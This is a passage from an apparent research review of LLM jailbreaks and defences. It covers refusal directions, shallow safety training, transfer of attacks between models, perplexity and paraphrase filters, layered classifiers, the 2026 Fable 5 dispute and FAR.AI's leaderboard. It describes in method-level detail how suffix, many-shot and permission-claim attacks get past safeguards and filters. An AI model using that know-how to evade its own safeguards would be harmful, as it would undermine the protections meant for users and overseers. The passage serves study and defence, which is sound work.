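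The single-direction account fails on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but removing a direction measured at the end of that reasoning worked no better. Removing a third direction, averaged over the reasoning, eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. The same model had hardly reacted to 128 many-shot examples in Dai and Patel's tests. Refusals that don't depend on one direction may also be harder to switch off with a prompt, though one model is thin evidence.

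Other work also finds that refusal has a more complicated structure than a single direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a refusal signal spread over several directions, and reports that no single component selectively controlled refusal in a 14-billion-parameter model with heavy safety training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of tasks a model can't do, and finds a distinct direction for each. Yet steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. That would explain why a single direction can control refusal well even if the model represents refusal in a more complex way.

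### Safety training that covers only the opening

Safety training itself may explain why refusals are so easy to switch off. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of an answer splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{opening})\times P(\text{rest}\mid\text{opening}).$$

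Suppose the detective-novel chatbot originally begins an answer with "The murderer is" half the time and, when it does, gives the right name 90% of the time. Training could make that opening appear only 0.01% of the time without changing how often the right name follows it. Spoilers would then almost disappear in ordinary use, but any prompt that restored the opening would bring them back. GCG searches for such a prompt, since its target is an opening that agrees to the request.

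The researchers compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base versions. They used 330 harmful requests paired with prewritten harmful answers, and found that the probabilities the two versions assigned to the answers' tokens differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that. They also made the base models begin their answers with a refusal. Opening with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the Llama 2 base model's share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining seldom go on to comply, so safety training can get good results by teaching a model little more than to open with a refusal.

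Training data and rewards both encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. During reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has almost no harmful continuations to correct.

To test whether deeper training would help, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. The table shows attack success rates before and after this fine-tuning.

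| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG suffix, the researchers' own requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied settings, the researchers' own requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The fine-tuning nearly stopped attacks that supply the start of an answer, which its examples most resemble. It also cut GCG's success rate on AdvBench by more than two-thirds, to 19.0%, although none of the new examples contained a suffix. This is good evidence that suffixes work partly because training is shallow. The attacks that still succeeded suggest that suffixes also work in some other way, and an adaptive attack aimed at more than the opening might have succeeded more often. Compared with an older OpenAI model's answers, the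 fine-tuned model's answers won 49.5% of the time and the original model's won 51.8%.

The hijacking experiments also show that a suffix does more than produce the first few words of the answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, the researchers supplied an agreeable opening to the answer and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks failed even with the opening in place. Supplying the opening also worked better with a GCG suffix than without one.

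The information needed for a refusal is still present after an answer's opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that reinserts the marker for the assistant's turn partway through an answer. The activations at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless answers, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. The activations at the answer's own tokens separated them much less clearly. Training can evidently make more use of this information. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training examples in stages, which nearly tripled the suppression of harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models.

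Shallow training gives models from different developers the same general weakness, since the developers use similar methods, but it doesn't explain why the same string exploits that weakness in several models.

### Models that represent text alike

Zou and colleagues had suspected that their suffixes worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on GPT-3.5's conversations. Angell and colleagues tested the broader idea that jailbreaks transfer between models with similar internal representations. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights.

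As with embeddings, the numbers in two models' activations don't correspond, so the researchers compared neighbourhoods instead. They ran each model on the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for every prompt, the 100 others with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is

$$\frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}.$$

If the two lists for a typical prompt share 50 neighbours, the similarity is $50/150$, or about 0.33. Using only harmless prompts should keep refusals from affecting the result.

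To measure transfer, they applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 adversarial inputs. They sampled ten answers to each input from every model. For all 380 combinations of source and target models, they checked how well a jailbreak's average score on the source predicted whether it would work on the target.

The prediction was never poor among the most similar models. It varied among dissimilar models, some of which also shared many jailbreaks. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights. This evidence is only a correlation, and models that represent text similarly may also have had similar training data and safety training.

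The researchers therefore made three pairs of models more alike by fine-tuning a "student" model in each pair on its "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals, to preserve its safety training, but none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. The two models in each pair came from different families.

When Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the typical overlap in neighbours grew from about 44 in 100 to 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, as did new suffixes made on the student after the fine-tuning. The paper shows the improvement in transfer only in graphs, so its size is less clear than the change in similarity.

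This is causal evidence, because transfer rose after the researchers intervened. It supports the suspicion about Vicuna and shows that a student model doesn't have to learn from harmful answers to become a better source of attacks. It is weaker evidence that similar representations explain the transfer. Transfer and similarity did not rise in step during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. The transfer score also includes only jailbreaks that are strong on the student. If the added refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, the jailbreaks that still counted would be stronger on average and might work better on any target. Training the student on a third model's answers would show how much of the gain depends on the teacher.

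### Identical training, different weaknesses

If models share weaknesses because they learned from similar data, two models trained on the same data should break on nearly the same jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), using 75 base models of a billion weights each. An earlier project had pretrained three of these models on each of 25 datasets. Models trained on the same dataset differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers made two chat models from each base model, 150 in all, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order.

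They then sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. The table shows how closely two models' rates agreed, after a correction for sampling noise.

| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Different pretraining data and different runs | 0.779 |

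Sharing training data made surprisingly little difference to which jailbreaks worked on a model. A new training run on the same data changed which ones worked far more than reordering the safety examples did, and changing the data as well added little. This pattern held for every dataset and at two smaller model sizes. The dataset did affect how often jailbreaks worked, accounting for about half of the variation between models, although that estimate is very uncertain.

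When models were trained on the same data in separate runs, the best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on another in only 27% of comparisons. Some weaknesses are evidently specific to one set of weights, like the "adversarial bugs" of image classifiers. This does not fit easily with a simple version of the account by Ilyas and colleagues, which traces shared weaknesses to shared data.

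Many jailbreaks still work across training runs. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run with the same data as they did on the first model, and 92% as often when the data differed too. An attacker who needs one working jailbreak would therefore lose little by preparing it on a different run, even though the exact ranking of prompts changes. The agreement is partly trivial, since all the models refuse the plainest requests and comply when the strongest templates are used. The 150 models also had the same architecture and safety data, so models from different companies could agree much less.

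### Poor training or shared representations

These findings support two explanations of why jailbreaks transfer. The first, which Wei and colleagues argued for in 2023, is that safety training generalises poorly. The second, which Angell and colleagues favour, is that models have a deeper flaw in how they represent their input. They point out that their student models came to share more jailbreaks with the teacher models without being trained on the teachers' responses to harmful requests.

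Experiments that changed the safety training favour the first explanation. Qi and colleagues made GCG much less effective with further training on a few hundred examples, without new pretraining. Meade and colleagues had also found that suffixes rarely transferred to most models trained on human preferences. If flawed representations made jailbreaks unavoidable, further training of an existing model shouldn't help so much.

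The results from Chang and colleagues suggest that which jailbreaks work on a model depends more on its pretraining than on its safety training. Repeating the safety training with the examples in a different order hardly changed which ones worked, while repeating the pretraining did. The gap between the two effects was nearly the same when they replaced the safety data with other public data. However, reordering examples is a small change, so the results are only weak evidence about what a different method of safety training would do.

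The explanations are compatible, because poor generalisation can leave gaps in safety training and shared representations can put those gaps in the same places. If two models group the same prompts together, safety training that covers only some of those groups will miss similar prompts in both. Better training could close the gaps, but until then an attack found on one model would often work on the other. A direct test would be to give copies of one base model very different kinds of safety training and see whether the same jailbreaks worked on all of them.

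Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers outside a company can't record the activations of its commercial models. The suffix statistics cover models only up to 13 billion parameters, and the similarity study only up to 70 billion. Strings that Hofer and colleagues made on a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two commercial models may represent text differently from the Qwen model, their safety training may cover more of the gaps, or a separate filter may have stopped the attack.

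## 2023 to 2026: from filters to layered safeguards

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against the new suffixes, all borrowed from research on image classifiers: detecting attacks, altering the input before it reaches the model, and training the model on hostile prompts. Attackers had broken image-based detectors even without seeing the detectors' weights. Defending language models proved easier, at least against GCG.

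### Flagging improbable text

Most suffixes are gibberish, so the simplest defence is to reject text to which a language model gives a low probability. A perplexity filter computes the average negative log-likelihood of the $n$ tokens in a prompt and rejects the prompt if

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) > T.$$

Jain and colleagues set the threshold $T$ to the highest value of any plain AdvBench request. The filter then caught every GCG prompt on four open models and 99% on a fifth.

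A short suffix can escape this filter in a long prompt because the filter uses only the average. Suppose that $T$ is 4 nats, that ordinary tokens have a negative log-likelihood of 3 nats each, and that the 20 tokens of a suffix have 9 nats each. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.2, and the filter rejects it. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the average is 3.06, and the prompt passes. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring each short stretch of text separately. With windows of ten tokens, it caught every GCG prompt on all five models.

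The filter also rejected 8.9% of harmless instructions on average, and 16% when Guanaco supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues thought no operator could accept rejecting about one in ten harmless requests. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that are both effective and low in perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding perplexity to GCG's loss, but the two aims conflicted. As they gave perplexity more weight, the attack soon did worse than plain requests. The best compromise used suffixes of 10 tokens instead of 20. These succeeded 52% of the time on average, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. If success and passing the filter were independent, about 17% of attempts would do both. That is a good result for such a crude defence, but Jain and colleagues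 attributed it to the weak search methods of the time, which might improve.

Attackers can also get past the filter without better search methods. The filter measures how unusual a text is, not what it means, and its threshold is set to let every plain AdvBench request through. A role-play script in ordinary English passes for the same reason. A many-shot prompt most likely passes too, because its repeated format makes the text more predictable as it goes on.

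### Altering the prompt

A suffix depends on its exact tokens, so having another model paraphrase the prompt should disrupt the suffix while preserving the request. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt before passing it on. They also tried a milder change, splitting some tokens at random, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

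| Model | Plain request | With suffix | Suffix, then paraphrase | Suffix, then split tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | – |

Paraphrasing cancelled nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which complied with almost every harmful request even without the suffix. Alpaca's compliance rate fell slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

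Having GPT-3.5 restate prompts lowered scores on a general test of following instructions by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the instruction instead of restating it. Jain and colleagues expected a larger drop for prompts that rely on in-context learning.

As a side effect, splitting tokens raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Its refusals evidently depended in part on the request appearing in its usual form, which fits the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues had described two months earlier.

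A paraphraser is also a language model, so an attacker can target it too. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a string that Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, rewrote as a chosen adversarial string with all ten tokens correct. They needed the paraphraser's weights to do this, and it would be much harder without them. But paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so a jailbreak that works through its meaning could survive without an attack on the paraphraser.

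### Training on hostile prompts

For image classifiers, the strongest known defence is adversarial training, which creates new attacks throughout training and teaches the model to handle them. An attack on an image takes a handful of gradient steps, but a GCG suffix can take hours on several processors, so it was impractical for Jain and colleagues to create new ones at every training step. Instead, they used hostile prompts written by people, with a refusal as the correct answer, and mixed them into a fifth of the training steps.

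Further training of this kind reduced Alpaca's compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%. When the requests carried an adversarial suffix, compliance fell only from 96% to 95%. Also training a model away from the harmful answers made it repeat a single token in response to almost every prompt.

This experiment tested a substitute that required less compute, so it provides little evidence about training on real suffixes. Qi and colleagues later had much more success by training on answers that turn into refusals partway through, but GCG still succeeded on nearly one request in five.

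### Attackers who know the defence

Defences usually look best in the papers that introduce them, which often test them against attacks that predate the defence. The windowed perplexity filter, for example, let through none of the standard suffixes but 32% of the best ones designed to evade it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes this point about the field as a whole, reporting that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attackers have an advantage that is hard to remove, because a developer has to settle on a defence before releasing it, and an attacker can then study it and choose an attack to suit. A defence's success against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones. This applies to several defences described earlier, including the single refusal that Chen and colleagues placed after a many-shot prompt.

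Jain and colleagues had argued for a more lenient standard. They thought that expecting a defence to fully resist an attacker who knows every weight was asking too much, and that a defence was worth having if it made attacks much harder or relied on parts the attacker couldn't inspect. They pointed to Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which owe much of their security to secret models. Commercial developers have since moved in this direction, putting several imperfect safeguards around the model to try to make it harder to get through all of them.

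### Safeguards around the model

The company that hosts a model controls everything between the user and the weights, so it can check incoming messages and outgoing answers. The most robust current systems resulted from more than a year of work on such safeguards, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent several layers of defence that July.

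A safeguard classifier is a smaller model that checks whether a request or answer is harmful and blocks it if so. Unlike a perplexity filter, it evaluates content, so it can catch a harmful request written in fluent English. Its task is also simpler than the chatbot's because it does not have to be helpful to the user. A chatbot has to be both helpful and safe, and Wei and colleagues called the conflict between these goals competing objectives.

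Several layers protect better when they fail independently. Suppose a disguised request gets past the input classifier 10% of the time, the chatbot then complies 20% of the time, and the output classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds once in 500 tries. If every disguise that gets past the input classifier also gets past the output classifier, it succeeds once in 50. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend independent filters, and point out that disguised or indirect wording often gets past text-only filters.

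Even a safeguard that fails only once in 500 attempts gives little protection against a patient attacker, who has an 86% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Account monitoring limits the number of attempts. If the company closes the account after 50, the chance drops to about 10%, although the attacker can open another account. Anthropic requires its business customers to let it keep data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days for reasons like this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and then detecting and stopping those that succeed.

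That is a more modest goal than building a model that never complies with harmful requests. It also depends on the developer controlling the system, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the classifiers. These layers therefore protect only hosted models.

### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents Anthropic's first version of the system as a defence against universal jailbreaks. It was tested over thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break a system. The grading was much stricter than a search for refusal phrases. A judge compared each answer with a list of topics that a useful answer would have to cover, and also considered its technical depth and whether it offered concrete steps. An answer that opened with "Sure" and then rambled would score badly.

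The successor system adds probes, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes it as efficient enough for production. A probe computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's own activations, much as one measures a component along the refusal direction. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the system treats the exchange as suspicious. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation. The new system also includes exchange classifiers, which consider the request and the answer together, and classifiers that work in two stages.

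Probes are likely to catch some jailbreaks that text filters miss. Timm and colleagues argue that a probe is tied to the model's own computation, so an attacker can't easily disguise a request from the probe while keeping it intelligible to the model. Research on refusal supports this by showing that a model's activations can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. A probe trained on harmfulness could therefore still flag the request, though one trained on the refusal signal would probably miss it.

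Participants recruited through the security company HackerOne tried to break Cunningham and colleagues' system, and the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, and FAR.AI each attacked various versions of it.

### The cost of false alarms

Since nearly all requests are harmless, even a very accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged harmless requests as often as the perplexity filter did, it would block nearly 90,000 of them.

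Anthropic chose to accept more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

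A hypothetical example shows how a margin helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, truly dangerous ones score at least 0.7, and the system blocks everything above 0.4. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 0.2 gets a borderline request through by moving it from 0.5 to 0.3, but a dangerous request falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and stays blocked. The attacker has technically jailbroken the system but gained little. If the threshold were 0.7, leaving no margin, the same jailbreak would have let the dangerous request through.

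The users affected by a wide safety margin often have legitimate reasons to ask. Defenders and attackers both need to find a software flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so safeguards that block attackers can also hinder defenders. Anthropic reported that many users complained the safeguards were too broad.

### Reasoning as a defence

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can use it for safety in two ways. They can train the model to work through a conflict between its rules and the user's instructions before it responds, a method called deliberative alignment. They can also have a monitor check the reasoning for signs that the model is complying with a harmful request. A user can ask for the answer in code or in another language, which may hide it from an output filter, but Timm and colleagues think a monitor has an advantage here because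 the reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's style instructions and may remain in plain text.

They also report that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to notice a manipulative prompt. That could weaken attacks that work by making the model start its answer agreeably, since the model now writes its reasoning first. But in FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave in to many jailbreaks at their highest reasoning settings.

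### The dispute of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had the new safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls because of a reported jailbreak.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the decision to a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night and the next morning. After hours of talks, the government sent Anthropic a letter forbidding access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

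The two sides disagreed about what the researchers had found. According to Anthropic, the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask.

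The administration believed that Anthropic would not take a warning seriously. White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos.

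Later that month, the argument widened to whether any model could meet the government's standard. Park (2026), in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, relays a Wired report that White House officials had told Anthropic to make Fable impossible to jailbreak before releasing it. Park is a weak source for the details because he describes Fable as a model that had not yet come out. Two days later, Fortune (2026) published a milder account from people familiar with the talks, who said officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with the government's security concerns. Meanwhile, more than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. According to The Decoder, they argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so.

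If officials did make the stronger demand, they asked for something no developer claims to offer. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that it suspected perfect resistance was not currently possible for anyone, and that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but research from the previous three years supports its view. None of the defences described so far stopped every attack. Under its assumptions, the theorem of Wolf and colleagues explains why training that only makes a behaviour rare can't rule it out.

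The government lifted the controls on 30 June, even though Anthropic had not produced a model that nobody could jailbreak. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The figure covers only that technique. The fix resembled the patches of early 2023, except that Anthropic changed a classifier around the model and left the other layers in place.

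Anthropic also proposed that companies agree on how to rate a jailbreak's severity. It is developing a draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much a jailbreak lets users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use in an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The Amazon finding would presumably rate low on this scale, because weaker models could do the same things. A universal jailbreak that unlocked abilities found only in Mythos would rate high even if experts needed months to discover it.

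### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of the safeguards on four leading models. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier. Their requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks.

The researchers built attacks from 67 components, many of them adapted from public papers, forums and code repositories. The components were 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 ways of encoding the text or turning it into an image, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. They allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand.

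Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds:

1. Each attack faced 8 requests in each of the five areas and had to succeed on at least 4 to go on in that area.
2. It then faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Finally, it faced all 72 requests in that area. If it succeeded on at least 75% of them, it counted as a universal jailbreak.

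The researchers estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend, on average, to find one such jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Found in 1,000 random attacks | Found in 500 expert-built attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

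More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one area. In cybersecurity alone, finding a Grok jailbreak by random search would cost about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement. None of the attacks worked on the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

The difference between these companies is too large to be explained by noise or judging errors. An answer counted as harmful only if three automated checks agreed. In a sample of 600 answers labelled by people, the checks wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes. At those error rates, a measured success rate of 75% implies a true rate of about 98%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

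The same strict screening means that the results for the two strongest models should be read with some caution. An attack that worked on 40% of requests would usually have been eliminated in the first round, although a persistent attacker might find it very useful. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is also consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, there could still be around 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The dollar figure for these models is a lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists.

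The largest omission is adaptive attacks, which search against a live target. Timm and colleagues excluded all of them, including GCG, because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale, but acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The components include a short technique related to many-shot jailbreaking, which inserts made-up examples of compliance into the conversation. The leaderboard measures resistance to new combinations of known techniques, and FAR.AI describes it as a floor, not a certificate of safety.

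The researchers tested each system through the company's developer interface, with any filters the company had installed. The scores therefore describe the whole system, and a good score does not prove that safety training has become deep or that the model itself has lost its weaknesses. FAR.AI had also helped test earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may have had more chance than some rivals to fix the weaknesses FAR.AI knows how to find.

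Some results suggest that weaknesses have a stable pattern. On Grok and Gemini, random attacks and the expert's attacks worked best in the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and area. The expert had mostly found more effective attacks on the same weaknesses. Some components raised the success rate on both models and in every area, while others raised it in some cases and had little effect or lowered it in others. Chang and colleagues found a similar mixture in small models, where strong jailbreaks carried over from one training run to another but their exact ranking did not.

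Others look more like ordinary patching. The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four areas were similar or higher. The developer apparently strengthened one area without fixing whatever weakness the areas share.

Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research had found that some jailbreaks make a model less capable, which would reduce the danger. But Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models improve, and they conclude that developers shouldn't rely on it.

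They also needed a model that would write several hundred harmful test requests, so they used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. Commercial models often refused even to rate the requests. The layered safeguards that protected Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't apply to a capable open model that anyone can download, and an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse.

### What attackers do in practice

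Researchers mostly test clever attacks, but on 4 August 2026 the security group Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompts recovered from the computers of real attackers who had been using chatbots and coding agents. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a summary of the analysis by Convective, a consultancy that sells AI services, reports that the logs contained no sophisticated encoding or technical tricks. Most of the time, the attackers simply said they had permission to do what they were asking for, and the model complied.

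These are only the attackers whose logs somebody recovered, and more careful ones may work differently. The summary omits success rates and the names of the models that complied, so it can't show how well the best current safeguards would have worked. Still, it fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that plain repetition often gets past a refusal, since an attacker has no reason to spend hours on a suffix when a sentence is enough.

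A false claim of permission is also difficult for a classifier to catch. A hired security tester and a criminal can send the same message, and the text doesn't show which of them is lying. Convective advises checking permission in a system that the conversation can't influence, and limiting what the model can do if somebody persuades it. One model in the logs came close to this by asking the attacker for written proof of authorisation. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 only to selected partners follows the same principle, since access depends on who the user is, not on what they say.

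Permission checks work only if the attacker keeps using a model that has them. In the Talos logs, after a model kept refusing, one attacker switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task.

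## New ideas, more effort or larger models: what produced the findings

The attackers in the Talos logs got what they wanted without research, but finding the suffixes and the many-shot attack required it. The kind of research involved is evidence about whether jailbreaks are systematic. If a weakness follows from how developers train and scale models, researchers should be able to find it by fairly ordinary means once the models exist, whereas an isolated bug might stay hidden until somebody has an unusual idea or a lot of luck.

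### Suffixes: familiar parts and a new target

Zou and colleagues describe three parts of their method: aiming for a reply that opens by agreeing to the request, using gradients to guide the search for a suffix, and optimizing over several requests and models at once. All three parts already existed in very similar forms, and Zou and colleagues attribute their success to combining them carefully.

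*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* attributes the lesser success of earlier attempts to the field's focus on classifiers. It adds that language models had only recently become powerful enough to make extracting harmful answers a reasonable goal.

The lack of a worthwhile target probably explains the delay better than the focus on classifiers does. Wallace and colleagues had already gone beyond classifiers in 2019 by attacking GPT-2, but GPT-2 had no refusals to get past. AutoPrompt appeared two years before ChatGPT. Once there were open chatbots with safety training, Carlini and colleagues tried automatic attacks on one within months.

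Another view is that the insight was to target the opening words of the model's reply. With that target, even AutoPrompt nearly always jailbroke Vicuna, which had mostly withstood the attacks by Carlini and colleagues a month earlier. Those attacks had targeted a toxic phrase, but the two tests also used different search methods and definitions of success, so the difference can't be credited to the target alone. GBDA and PEZ mostly failed even with the new target, and AutoPrompt's universal suffix succeeded far less often than GCG's on Llama 2. A competent search with a good target was enough to jailbreak a lightly trained model, but a better-trained model also required a better search.

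The target wasn't new either, since people had been writing prompts by hand that asked chatbots to begin with "Sure". The new step was to combine this trick with a search strong enough to exploit it.

None of this guaranteed that the strings would work on commercial chatbots, which was the most surprising result. Zou and colleagues discovered it by testing the strings on those chatbots. They didn't need a large model of their own, because the models they used to develop the strings had 7 to 13 billion weights.

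### The few-shot attack before 2024

Many-shot jailbreaking also had a predecessor. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, May 2023) sorted jailbreaks by the level of language they exploit, from spelling to social context. One jailbreak it lists is "few-shot hacking", in which the prompt contains misleading examples. In the paper's illustration, the prompt labels a friendly sentence "negative" and a hostile one "positive", then asks for the label of a new sentence. This corrupts a classification task and involves no refusal, so it only loosely resembles the 2024 attack.

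A much closer one is the "In-Context Attack", which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. (The first author, Zeming Wei, is not the Wei of *Jailbroken*.) They took 20 harmful requests from AdvBench and used GCG, the suffix attack, to get Vicuna to answer them. They then put up to 20 of these exchanges in front of a new request. The table shows the success rates, with a dash where the examples didn't fit in the context window.

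| Examples | Vicuna, AdvBench | Llama 2, AdvBench | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 5 | 45% | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 87% | 58% | 46% | 32% |
| 15 | 89% | – | 79% | 55% |
| 20 | – | – | 81% | 65% |

These results already show the main pattern of 2024, in which a model that refuses after five examples complies after more. But they come from a revised version of the paper that cites work from April 2024, so some may be later than Anthropic's. The GPT-4 figures are much higher than Anthropic's for Claude 2.0 after a similar number of examples, but the models differ, and the AdvBench rates may be inflated because the examples came from the same repetitive set as the test requests.

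The paper also includes a theorem, which uses the same kind of mixture as Wolf and colleagues. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the harmful component, and suppose that each example favours that component by more than $\Delta$ nats. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within $\epsilon$ of the harmful component's, it is enough to use

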